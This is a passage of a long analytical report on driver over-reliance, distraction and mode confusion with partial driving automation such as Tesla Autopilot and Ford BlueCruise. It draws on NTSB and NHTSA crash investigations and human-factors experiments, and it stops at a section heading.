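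This finding is about drivers' beliefs, but the agency had little direct evidence of them. Its staff examined crashes, tested cars, questioned Tesla and its competitors, consulted human-factors specialists and reviewed research on partial automation. Neither of its two closing documents mentions a survey of owners' beliefs. The agency inferred their expectations from the system's design and how people drove with it. Vehicle logs can show that a driver did not brake, but they look much the same whether she was reading a message or watching a truck and waiting for the car to slow down.

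At San Antonio, a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid the stationary Honda. At Philadelphia, a Hyundai swerved round the stopped cars moments before the Ford hit them. The Volvo researchers had tested almost exactly this sequence and published their results three years before BlueCruise went on sale. But the San Antonio driver was mostly looking away from the road, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, so neither case shows an alert driver who saw the obstacle clearly and waited for the car to act. The NTSB's six crashes include no clear example of such a driver, so there is still no well-documented crash that matches the best laboratory demonstration of this mechanism.

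Surveys give more direct evidence of what owners think. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed regular users of three partial-automation systems. Twelve per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and just over half of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

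Even the lowest figure is about one regular user in eight. But users can feel comfortable without holding a mistaken belief. An owner may know that her car can miss a stopped vehicle and still feel relaxed because it never has. The differences also can't be attributed to the systems alone, because people choose which car to buy, and a hands-free system such as Super Cruise explicitly allows part of what the question describes.

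### Does the name matter?

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because, in its view, the word suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to believe that the automation is more capable than it is. Other companies generally chose more cautious words, such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which present the driver and the system as working together.

Lee and See's account makes this plausible, because a buyer knows the system's name before she has driven the car. Some evidence also suggests that names affect first impressions. Eric Teoh, also of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five systems without saying who made them. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", and no other name got more than 33 per cent. The other names included Super Cruise, which, unlike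 Autopilot, was a hands-free system.

In the owner survey, Super Cruise users, not Autopilot users, were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, which suggests that the name is not the main influence on people who use these systems regularly. The low figure for ProPILOT Assist fits NHTSA's argument, though that system also differed from the others in how it drove. BlueCruise also has a fairly modest name, yet the NTSB found over-reliance in both of the Ford crashes. A name probably influences people most before they have used the system, and less once they have driven with it for months.

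### Did the drivers understand their cars?

The NTSB's findings seem to conflict. In its Williston report, the NTSB found that the driver's pattern of use showed over-reliance and a lack of understanding of Autopilot's limitations. But in its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, it wrote that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it had investigated, which included Williston.

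The two statements are compatible if the Williston driver was familiar with Autopilot but still misunderstood it. A driver can know the controls and have used the system for thousands of miles, yet be wrong about what the car will do when a truck crosses its path, because she has never seen it happen. Long use might even make that error more likely, since all those miles went well.

The NTSB had good evidence that the driver relied on Autopilot too much, but much weaker evidence that he did so because he misunderstood it. He died in the crash, so investigators could only infer what he believed from how he used the system. A driver who understood its limits and took the risk anyway could have left the same record. In its report, the NTSB left open whether he knew of Tesla's guidance.

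### What instruction can and cannot fix

Researchers who find that people misunderstand automation often recommend explaining it to them better. The Körber experiment gives that advice some support, since an introduction changed how people drove and whether they crashed. But in the Volvo experiments, 16 of 60 drivers crashed after training on what the car would miss.

One possible reason is timing. Körber's participants heard the introduction just before a 17-minute drive, whereas the Volvo drivers had often been trained days earlier and then spent half an hour in a car that worked almost perfectly. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust learned from driving may override trust learned from instruction. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that trust fell after a malfunction and recovered once the automation worked properly again. Walker, Forster and colleagues, in *Trust in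 automated vehicles*, likewise concluded that experience is vital to calibrating trust. An owner warned at the dealership will have months of contrary experience by the time she needs the warning.

However, the Volvo experiments do not show that instruction is useless. No group faced the unbraked obstacle without any instruction, so nobody knows how many uninstructed drivers would have hit it. In the closest comparison, where the obstacle was the bag and drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, five of 16 crashed after reading the manual and four of 15 after the training. Groups this small could produce similar results whether the training halved the crash rate or had no effect.

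Suppose a driver has learned, correctly, that her car brakes for 999 out of every 1,000 stopped vehicles. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and when she sees a stopped vehicle ahead, she will expect the car to brake. If a fatal crash costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, leaving the braking to the car still costs her $10,000 on average each time, while braking herself costs almost nothing. She needs to be taught a rule about when to act more than she needs an accurate opinion of the car. But a driver who brakes for everything the car might miss does much of the braking that the cruise control is meant to do, and many owners would probably stop following the rule after it had proved unnecessary a few dozen times.

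The NTSB's 2026 statement makes basic training for new owners look even less promising. If unfamiliarity played no part in these crashes, the drivers already knew much of what such training would have taught them. They might have learned something from precise information about the system's limits, but Ford's manual left out the 65 mph limit on slowing for stationary vehicles. Even specific knowledge may not be enough. The Mountain View driver had complained about his car's behavior before the crash, but he was still relying on Autopilot when it steered him out of his lane.

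## Phones, screens and habits formed over months

The Mountain View driver knew that Autopilot sometimes swerved at one spot on his way to work. On the morning he crashed there, a strategy game was open on his phone. He had a specific reason to watch the road there, but the game was more interesting, so misplaced trust doesn't fully explain this.

In its report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB distinguishes two forms of driver disengagement. A driver's mind may wander unintentionally to work while she faces the road, or she may decide to do something else, such as answer a message. Laboratory work on vigilance dealt with the first form. Researchers learned little about the second from this work, because people watching a clock or a simulated road in an experiment usually have nothing else to do.

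Crash investigators can often use phone records to show that a driver was using a device, but they can hardly ever show that a driver's mind had wandered, because daydreaming leaves no record. Deliberate distraction may therefore look more important in crash reports than it is.

### What drivers did when they were free to choose

To measure how willing drivers are to turn to other activities, researchers have to offer those activities and leave drivers free to ignore them. Many experiments on automation don't do this. Hergeth and colleagues, for example, gave every participant the same visual task. Assigning a task is a sensible way to study how well distracted people notice a problem and recover, but it can't show how many of them would have chosen to be distracted.

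An early study that let people choose what to do in a self-driving car suggested that they would do very little. Levitan and Bloomfield (1996), in *Drivers' Activities and Information Needs in an Automated Highway System*, filmed 36 people in a simulator while their car drove itself for at least 34 minutes. Half were aged 25 to 34 and half were 65 or over. They had no duty to supervise the car, and its pedals did nothing while it was in the automated lane. Staff had encouraged them to bring something to do, but almost nobody did. One person read a newspaper and one did a crossword. Participants mostly used a laptop that the researchers had mounted in the car to show trip information. Thirteen closed their eyes for five seconds or more at least once.

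The researchers then asked six other people to make eight simulated commutes over four working days. Only two of them brought something to do on the seventh trip. This surprised the researchers, because the drivers knew by then that they would have almost half an hour without driving. An experimenter sat in the back seat throughout, which may have discouraged them from reading a book. The drivers also had no smartphones. Anyone relying on this study to predict how drivers would behave twenty years later would have badly underestimated the problem.

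Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, got a much stronger response. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, they offered 49 drivers diversions including magazines, puzzles, snacks, a radio and a DVD player. Each person drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. The first drive was manual. On the second, the car controlled its speed for 25 drivers and its steering for the other 24. On the third, it controlled both for everyone. The table shows the average share of each journey during which the DVD was playing.

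| Function automated on the second drive | First drive: manual | Second drive: one function | Third drive: both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

In the third and last drive, the DVD was playing for about a third of the time across both groups. Since 24 people never switched it on in any drive, the other 25 must have had it on for about two-thirds of that drive, on average. Even the people who never used the DVD looked less at the road ahead as the car took over more of the driving.

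DVD use hardly rose when the car controlled only its speed, but rose much more when the car steered. Carsten and colleagues suggest that steering forces drivers to keep watching the road, because a small error in direction soon takes the car out of its lane. A driver who controls only the speed can safely look away for several seconds if no car is close in front. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, moving from Level 1 cruise control to Level 2 is riskier than it looks.

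These drivers had more reason to relax than a Tesla owner does, because the researchers told them that the automation was 100 per cent reliable, although they also told them to take the same care as on a real road. Everyone had the most automation on their third trip along the same motorway, so boredom may account for some of the increase. Drivers who played a film may not always have watched it. The eye tracker recorded more glances towards the side where the screen was, but Carsten and colleagues do not report how long individual glances lasted.

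They also anticipated an argument that would follow the crashes. They wrote that drivers might feel entitled to do other things, because otherwise the only benefit of automation would be reduced effort, and that designers might then find it hard to keep insisting that the driver was responsible.

A year later, Llaneras, Salinger and Green (2013), in *Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied a system closer to Autopilot on a test track. It could steer and keep its distance on freeways but left part of the driving to the driver. They compared it with adaptive cruise control alone and found meaningful differences in where drivers looked while doing another task. They concluded that if a system was reliable but did not monitor or restrict its users, drivers would probably take up other tasks more often, including risky ones that drew longer glances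 away from the road. Autosteer did monitor drivers to some extent, by checking for hands on the wheel, but that check could not detect long glances away from the road.

The clearest summary from before the cut-off is a 2014 review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. Across 12 studies, drivers completed 12 per cent more tasks on an in-car display with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161 per cent more when both speed and steering were automated. The reviewers concluded that drivers of highly automated cars were likely to do things unrelated to driving. They also found that automation could make drivers more aware of their surroundings if they had a reason to look for hazards, but less aware if they were busy with something else. The 161 per cent increase partly reflects drivers having more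 attention to spare, so it does not measure only their willingness to do other tasks.

These studies give a better idea of what drivers would do than of how long they would look away. NHTSA's guidelines for built-in equipment offer a rough standard. As the NTSB summarises them, a driver should be able to complete a task with glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. At 70 mph, a car travels about 205 feet in two seconds. A film or a strategy game is hard to follow within those limits, so a driver who chooses either has probably already accepted looking away for longer.

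### Google's warning

Google saw the same behavior on real roads. In its self-driving car project's report for October 2015, the company described lending a prototype in 2012 to employees from outside the project. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was recording them. Over the following weeks, Google saw some alarming behavior, including a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. The company decided to work on cars that needed no supervision.

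Google's account is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the company did not say how many employees behaved this way or how often, and the story supported its commercial argument for full automation. The account hardly qualifies as a prediction either, since it was published at about the time Tesla released Autosteer, although Google had known about the problem for roughly three years. Still, the employees had more reason to behave well than owners in their own cars, because they had been warned, had signed promises and knew they were on camera.

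### The Mountain View crash

The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple who also developed games. He had owned his Model X for about four months. His wife said he was very familiar with Autopilot and watched videos about it. She also remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel while using it.

On Friday 23 March 2018 the driver took his son to preschool and left for work at 8:59 a.m. Autopilot was on for more than three-quarters of the trip, including the last 19 minutes. At about 9:27 he was approaching an interchange on US Highway 101 where an exit lane splits off to the left. A paved triangle, called a gore, separates the exit from the main lanes and ends at a concrete barrier.

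The lines along the right-hand edge of the gore were worn and faded. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had probably lost track of the lane for a moment, or had picked up a stronger line on the left. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason, but the car's data show what happened next:

| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | Followed another car about 83 feet ahead at 64 to 66 mph |
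| 5.9 seconds | Steered left towards the gore, about 560 feet from the barrier, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | Lost the car ahead, now being fully inside the gore, and began accelerating from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 seconds | Hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph |

Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, because Tesla had not designed them to detect this kind of object. The driver did not brake or steer. The crash cushion should have absorbed some of the impact, but another car had wrecked it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

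He had dealt with the same fault before. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered towards the gore many times. On the Monday of that week he messaged a friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators found two similar swerves in the car's data, one that Monday and one on 27 February. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. If he had reacted as quickly on the Friday, he would have had almost four seconds to spare.

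He probably didn't, because he appears to have been playing the game on his phone. It was the frontmost application when he crashed. In the last eleven and a half minutes the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the NTSB's estimate of 200 for playing online. Logs also show that he played on his way to work every day that week. On the Wednesday, two days after his message about the median, the game was active about six minutes before he reached work, when he was probably near the same interchange. The records can't show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed. His wife said he loved playing games on his phone but never did so while driving.

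The NTSB identified the probable cause as Autopilot's limitations combined with the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. It found that the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to be complacent and inattentive.

The two forms of disengagement are hard to separate here. The driver chose to play the game, but he probably didn't choose to play it through the one stretch of road where he knew the car might swerve. More likely, the game absorbed him and he didn't notice how close he was to that stretch. Neither the vigilance experiments nor the DVD study included quite this situation, in which someone knows exactly where a system fails and then loses track of where he is.

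### Would he have played without Autopilot?

People use phones in ordinary cars too. The NTSB cites a 2018 national survey in which 9.7 per cent of drivers were using a phone at a typical moment in daylight. It also cites a study of everyday driving in instrumented cars, in which drivers handling a phone had 3.6 times the usual risk of a crash. Evidence that a driver was using a phone when a Tesla crashed is therefore not enough to show that automation led the driver to pick it up.

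The Mountain View logs don't establish whether the driver waited until Autopilot was on before playing. It was on every time they record him playing, but that could be coincidence. If he used Autopilot for three-quarters of every commute, as he did on the day of the crash, and played whether or not it was on, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all five days would show him playing with it on. To show that automation changed his behavior, investigators would have needed records of what he did in the same car with Autopilot off.

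Being paid to supervise automation doesn't necessarily keep people attentive. In March 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that its operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the entire trip. The car's system was more ambitious than Autopilot, but like a driver using Autopilot, she had to watch the road and step in when needed.

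### What happens after the first week

Naturalistic studies can compare the same drivers with the automation on and off. Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards. The comparison is fairly good because the driver, the car and usually the road were the same. But people often take over because something needs their attention, so they may have been looking at the road more than usual afterwards.

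A comparison of this kind doesn't show whether the habit grows, because that requires following people from the start. John Gaspar and Cher Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week. A week is long enough to see how people drive without an observer in the car, but hardly long enough for them to form a lasting habit.

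Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and his colleagues ran a longer trial, published in 2021 as *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They lent cars to 20 people for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car centred in its lane. According to Input's *A little automation goes a long way in distracting drivers*, the two groups were about equally distracted at first. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

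If the trial had ended after a few days, it might have shown that automatic steering made little difference. The difference between the two cars also fits Carsten and colleagues' suggestion that steering is what keeps drivers attentive, although only ten people drove each car and the cars differed in other ways.

Reagan and colleagues counted taking both hands off the wheel as disengagement, but a driver can do that and still watch the road, so the doubling they found does not show that drivers spent twice as long looking away. The volunteers may also have stopped caring about the cameras after a few weeks, which would make them appear more distracted over time even if their trust in the car had not changed.

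Another comparison suggests that distraction can keep growing for longer than a month. The safety foundation of AAA, the American motoring organisation, published an analysis of whether drivers do more unrelated tasks, and look away from the road for longer, when driver assistance is on (AAA, 2019). Owners who were used to their systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when the systems were on as when they were off. Drivers who had borrowed a car for a few weeks showed no such increase, and if anything were more attentive with the systems on.

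The second result conflicts somewhat with the Volvo trial, in which a month was enough. This may be because the AAA comparison averaged over the whole loan, including the cautious first days. The owners and borrowers were also different people. Someone who buys a car with these systems may already want to do other things while driving, so the gap between the groups can't all be attributed to experience.

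Reagan and others (2025) followed people using Autopilot for a month and found that they adapted to its reminders to pay attention, as well as learning how the car steers. A habit formed over months may therefore include knowing how long a driver can be inattentive before the car responds.

Both the Mountain View and the San Antonio drivers had much more experience with their cars than the participants in these trials. The Mountain View driver had owned his for about four months. The San Antonio driver had driven his more than 11,000 miles, or 200 times the distance that Carsten's participants travelled with both functions automated, though he did not have BlueCruise on for all of it. His brief glances at the road before the crash resemble the behavior of the experienced owners in the AAA analysis more than that of the borrowers. But nobody recorded how he used BlueCruise in his first week,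 so it is unknown whether the habit had grown.

### Did the experiments get the size wrong?

The studies published between 2012 and 2014, before Autosteer went on sale, correctly found that drivers do more of other things when the car both steers and controls its speed. It is much less clear whether they overstated or understated the increase. In the Leeds simulator, DVD use rose from 1.6 per cent of the journey to 43.7 per cent in the group that had automatic steering first, while the Volvo drivers' signs of disengagement roughly doubled over a month. The Leeds figures compare automated with manual driving, whereas the Volvo figure compares the end of a month with its beginning, so the larger increase at Leeds does not show that the laboratory exaggerated the problem.

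The Leeds experiment may have overstated or understated how readily owners look away from the road. Its drivers could not get hurt, had a DVD player beside them and had heard that the automation never failed, all of which would make them readier to look away than an owner on a motorway. But they were in a laboratory and knew that researchers were studying them, and they had not had thousands of miles in which to learn that looking away usually does no harm. Telling people that the car is perfectly reliable may quickly give them some of the confidence that owners build up over months. If so, the experiment could have been roughly right about experienced owners while exaggerating how much new ones look away.

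The more serious weakness of these experiments was that they provided very little evidence about how drivers' behavior changes over time. Levitan and Bloomfield's simulated commute was a good idea, but it covered only six people over four days, and its results gave no sign that a strong habit would develop. An engineer reading this work in 2014 would have had good reason to expect drivers to pick up their phones, but she could not have learned from it whether to expect this in the first hour or the fourth month. A new owner's caution could easily have persuaded her that the problem was small.

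She might also have paid too much attention to averages. About half of the Leeds drivers never switched the DVD on, while the others had it playing for most of the last drive. If owners divide in the same way, a moderate average could hide a large group who hardly watch the road and would be the most likely to end up in a crash report.

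## Not knowing whether the automation is on

A driver with mode confusion is wrong about whether the automation is on, unlike one who plays a film while her car is in fact steering. She may lean on the wheel as she reaches for a bag, switch off the automatic steering without noticing, and keep reaching while nobody steers. Researchers studied mode confusion closely in airliners long before Tesla sold Autosteer.

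### Pilots who lost track of the mode

The idea that people can lose track of a machine's mode started with simple devices such as word processors. The same action can have a different effect in each mode, so a user who has lost track will do the wrong thing. Such mistakes did little harm while machines had few modes and only reacted to what people did, because they showed up quickly.

Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995) that newer automation had made the problem more serious. Airline pilots had at least five automatic ways to change altitude and had to work out what the computer was doing from several displays. The computer could also change mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reached a preset altitude. A pilot could therefore be wrong about the mode without touching anything, and might make a dangerous mistake by failing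 to act.

One of their examples was the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the computer ignores any programmed altitude limits. One of the three ways to enter this mode was indirect, by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one already selected. The pilot probably did not realise he was that close, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or to check for one. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, which was too late with the engines at idle.

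Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator for an hour. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it, though three of them remembered when prompted. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

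Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The indications for that signal disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. The researchers concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to show a change.

These figures don't show how often pilots get confused in service, because the researchers chose situations that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. They also only asked about the abandoned take-off, and pilots might act differently with their hands on the levers. But the work came out 20 years before Autosteer and described people who knew their equipment well, had it in front of them, and were still wrong about what it was doing.

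### When only the steering switches off

A Tesla has far fewer modes than an airliner, but its cruise control can run without Autosteer, so the car can lose its automatic steering and continue at the same speed. *Autopilot Features*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, states that the driver is responsible for steering when only the cruise control is on.

That makes the loss of automated steering hard to feel. A driver who brakes to cancel everything notices the car slowing down, but one who cancels only the steering on a straight road may notice nothing until the car starts to drift. The 2026 version of Tesla's Model S manual describes an icon on the instrument panel, a steering wheel that is blue while Autosteer is steering and grey when it is available but off. But a driver who is watching the road, as she should, or reading her phone is not looking at the icon.

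The driver can also switch off the automated steering herself without meaning to. In many Teslas, the attention check required a little force on the wheel, but too much force cancelled Autosteer. She used the same wheel to show she was attentive, correct the car's path and switch off Autosteer, while the pilots had separate controls for most of their modes.

### Thirty-four drivers on real roads

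The driving-simulator experiments of the 1990s can't show whether drivers who did nothing knew that a function had stopped. The strongest evidence on mode confusion from before October 2015 comes from flight simulators. Researchers on automated driving were aware of the issue. In interviews in April and May 2015, 12 human-factors specialists indicated that automated cars, up to and including Level 4, should inform the driver of their operational status. But the interviews were not published until 2017, after Autosteer had gone on sale.

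The on-road studies came later still. In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England, for about 40 minutes each. All had used driver-assistance features before, and a safety driver sat beside them. The researchers counted five cases of mode confusion, among four of the drivers, in which the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was not.

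Some drivers had failed to switch Autopilot on properly. One used the control stalk, let go of the wheel, and then saw from the display that the car was still in manual mode. Others had misread the display, or had pushed the wheel and switched Autopilot off without realising. One driver wanted to find out whether Autopilot would take an exit, and kept both hands hovering near the wheel to be safe. A small push on the wheel then switched Autopilot off, but the driver's hands kept hovering and nobody was steering. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel again and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

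This driver was alert, watching the road and prepared for trouble, so the research on vigilance and distraction would have given no reason to expect a problem. But the study probably overstates how often such errors happen. The drives were originally part of research on handing over control, so the experimenters prompted participants to switch between manual and automated driving, and each switch was another chance to get the mode wrong. The participants had also had only a brief introduction to Autopilot.

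*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) cites two other on-road studies with similar findings, by Endsley (2017) and by Wilson and others (2020). Endsley, an expert in how people keep track of automation, recorded her own experiences with a Model S over six months and reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's experience can't establish how common the problem is, but hers suggests that practice and knowledge of the research don't prevent it.

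Wilson and others observed 21 people driving a partially automated car on a public highway. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Sometimes they still believed the car was driving itself when they were responsible for driving it. The researchers attributed this partly to weak cues about the current mode and mode changes.

The three studies cover 34 drivers in all, too few to estimate a rate. But they show that people make this error on ordinary roads, sometimes within their first hour in the car.

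### Do drivers know the rules?

A driver can lose track of the mode because she has the rule wrong, for instance if she thinks Autosteer comes back by itself after she turns the wheel. She can also know the rule but fail to notice that she has turned the wheel hard enough for it to apply. The Kim study has some evidence on the first kind of error. In its online survey, 838 licensed drivers answered questions about who would control the car's steering, speed and distance after they intervened in various ways.

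Most participants understood that they would have to steer after overriding the car's steering, but they were divided on whether they or the car would then control speed and distance. After pressing the brake, 87 per cent expected to control the speed themselves, and 77 per cent expected to steer. More than 99 per cent said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention in a partially automated car.

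The survey suggests that few drivers would cancel the steering on purpose and then expect the car to steer. If that is right, drivers in override crashes are more likely to have missed the override than to have misunderstood it. But only 229 of the respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. The survey also described a clear, deliberate action, such as turning the wheel to override the car. An accidental nudge doesn't feel like a deliberate action, and nobody prompts the driver afterwards to think about who is in charge.

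The disagreement about speed is understandable, because there is no general rule to learn. Kim and colleagues compared the owner's manuals of nine brands and found that the way to switch the functions on and off varies by brand. For example, pressing the brake while both functions are running does not switch off the same ones in every model. A driver who changes cars or rents one may wrongly assume that the new car works like her old one.

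### The inadvertent-override crashes

The 111 override crashes in NHTSA's file began with Autopilot on. The driver then turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, or made several smaller inputs that changed the car's direction. Autosteer switched off, but cruise control stayed on and held the speed. Without lane centring, the car drifted out of its lane and generally ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

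In 43 (78 per cent) of the 55 crashes that staff examined in detail, less than five seconds passed between the override and the crash. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a car 6.5 feet wide is travelling at 70 mph in the middle of a 12-foot lane, and a tug on the wheel leaves it pointing two degrees to the right. It moves sideways at about 3.6 feet per second and has less than three feet to spare on that side, so it reaches the line in under a second. If the shoulder is ten feet wide, the car is off the pavement less than three seconds later.

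Mode confusion in these crashes is much briefer than in cockpits, where a pilot could be wrong about the mode for minutes. If a driver overrides Autosteer without realizing it and her car leaves the road four seconds later, she was wrong about the mode for only those four seconds. To avoid the crash, she would have had to notice the override almost at once or look up and see the car drifting. An attentive driver would probably notice the drift and correct it even if she didn't know which functions were on, because a car heading for the edge of the road needs steering in any mode.

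This may be why NHTSA named driver disengagement, coupled with the design of Autopilot, as the key contributor to the crashes, rather than mode confusion alone. Disengagement and mode confusion make each other worse. A driver who is turned towards the back seat is more likely to pull on the wheel by accident and less likely to see what happens next. In an ordinary car the same pull would also send her towards the shoulder, but she would know that steering was her job and might not have turned round in the first place.

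### How much weight the numbers can bear

Of the 467 crashes that NHTSA sorted into its three main types, 24 per cent were override crashes and 45 per cent were frontal crashes. The override share was similar in both rounds, at 22 per cent in the detailed one and 26 per cent in the later one. A substantial minority of the crashes therefore fit a mechanism that the main laboratory work on complacency did not cover.

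The override crashes were much less deadly than the frontal ones, which account for all 13 fatal crashes in the three groups. If the two types were equally likely to be fatal, the chance of all 13 being frontal would be only about one in 280. In the detailed round, the 55 override crashes injured one person and the 143 frontal crashes injured 49. A car that scrapes along a barrier probably slows down more gradually than one that hits a stopped truck, though the override crashes could easily have been worse on a road with trees or oncoming traffic.

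The evidence does not establish that mode confusion caused 24 per cent of these crashes. NHTSA's fuller account states only that it "appeared" that drivers "may have" switched off Autosteer inadvertently or unknowingly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency's closing summary, describes the override as inadvertent without qualification. Vehicle logs record the force on the wheel and the state of the automation, and staff had to infer the rest. A driver who fell asleep and slumped against the wheel, and so had no belief about whether Autosteer was on, could leave much the same record as one who nudged the wheel while reading a message.

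Investigators can sometimes infer something about what a driver believed from a log. At Williston, NHTSA found that the driver had raised his cruise control's set speed to 74 mph less than two minutes before impact. He very probably knew it was on, and Autopilot was running when he crashed. That crash looks like a failure to watch the road, with no sign of mode confusion. But a driver who overrides the automation and crashes four seconds later has little time for a second action that would show what he thought.

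The count may also be too low because of how NHTSA sorted its cases. It set aside 81 crashes, seven of them fatal, as unrelated to Autopilot or because the system was not fully engaged. A driver who thought she had switched Autopilot on, let go of the wheel and crashed would belong in this group, although hers is the clearest kind of mode confusion. Banks and colleagues saw a driver on an English road wrongly believe that Autopilot had been switched on. The group may also include drivers who blamed Autopilot as an excuse, and cases in which a police officer or reporter guessed that it was on. The published figures don't show how many of the 81 crashes involved mode confusion.

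Minor crashes are likely to be missing too. In most cases, Tesla's cars automatically report a crash only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. If override crashes are usually mild, as the injury figures suggest, they may have gone unreported more often than frontal crashes.

### Steering that gives way to the driver

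Autopilot resisted a driver's steering, and if she persisted, Autosteer switched off until she turned it on again. The other makers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, suspended lane centring while she did so, and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA objected mainly that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. A driver who has to turn Autosteer back on each time she moves over for a truck will probably stop doing so.

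The other design also helps with mode confusion. Suppose the driver reaching for her bag pulls on the wheel in one of these cars. Lane centring stops while she is pulling and starts again when she lets go, even if she never noticed that it had stopped. Her belief that the car is steering is therefore wrong for only a second or two.

Having lane centring resume by itself after an override is not a complete remedy, because the driver does not command that change, and similar uncommanded changes caught out pilots. The system may be unable to resume if a strong pull has already pointed the car at the shoulder or if the lane markings have worn away, and a driver who has learned to expect it to resume will be slow to take over. NHTSA's closing documents contain no count of override crashes in the other makers' cars. Nobody has shown that fewer of those cars run off the road, so the case for their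 design rests on how it works.

A carmaker could instead switch off the cruise control whenever the driver overrides the steering, so that she would feel the car start to slow. But on a busy motorway, a car that slows every time its driver nudges the wheel is a hazard to the traffic behind, and drivers would soon find it annoying.

Banks and colleagues would go much further and give up partial automation. They argue that the driver should either keep control of steering or speed, or leave all the driving to a car that doesn't need her. That would prevent override crashes, because automatic steering can't switch off unnoticed in a car that doesn't have it. It would also take away a feature owners paid for. Tesla kept the feature and, in its December 2023 recall, offered a remedy meant partly to reduce mode confusion. NHTSA then closed its old inquiry and, on the same day, opened a new one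 into whether the remedy worked.

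## What drivers did in the last seconds before impact

A driver who switches off Autosteer by accident may have only a few seconds before the car leaves the road, but drivers in the frontal crashes often had longer. The car was still holding its lane, the obstacle was straight ahead, and braking would often have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments measuring how quickly people take back control from an automated car. The results help show whether the drivers who crashed reacted too slowly or never reacted.

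### How researchers time a take-over

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that many later ones resemble. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it signaled them to take over, which makes it a Level 3 system. Participants worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the center console, and a running score encouraged them to concentrate on it.

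After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right lane. At that moment the participant's car issued a take-over request by sounding a tone and lighting an icon on the instrument panel. Half of the participants were then five seconds from the accident, and the other half were seven.

The researchers recorded when each person looked up from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and braked or steered. Take-over time runs from the request to that last step. Steering counted only if the driver turned the wheel by at least two degrees, because people often nudge it just to steady the car. Braking counted only if the driver pressed the pedal a tenth of the way down.

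People with five seconds' warning began braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and people with seven seconds' warning began after 3.10, so the delay used up about half of the extra two seconds. A comparison group that drove the same road by hand, without a warning tone, responded after about 1.2 seconds in the five-second condition, although that average comes from only four people.

Participants who had been riding in the automated car also braked and swerved two to three times as hard as the manual drivers, and only a few looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. If another car had been in the blind spot, a driver who took over quickly could still have hit it.

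### What makes people slower

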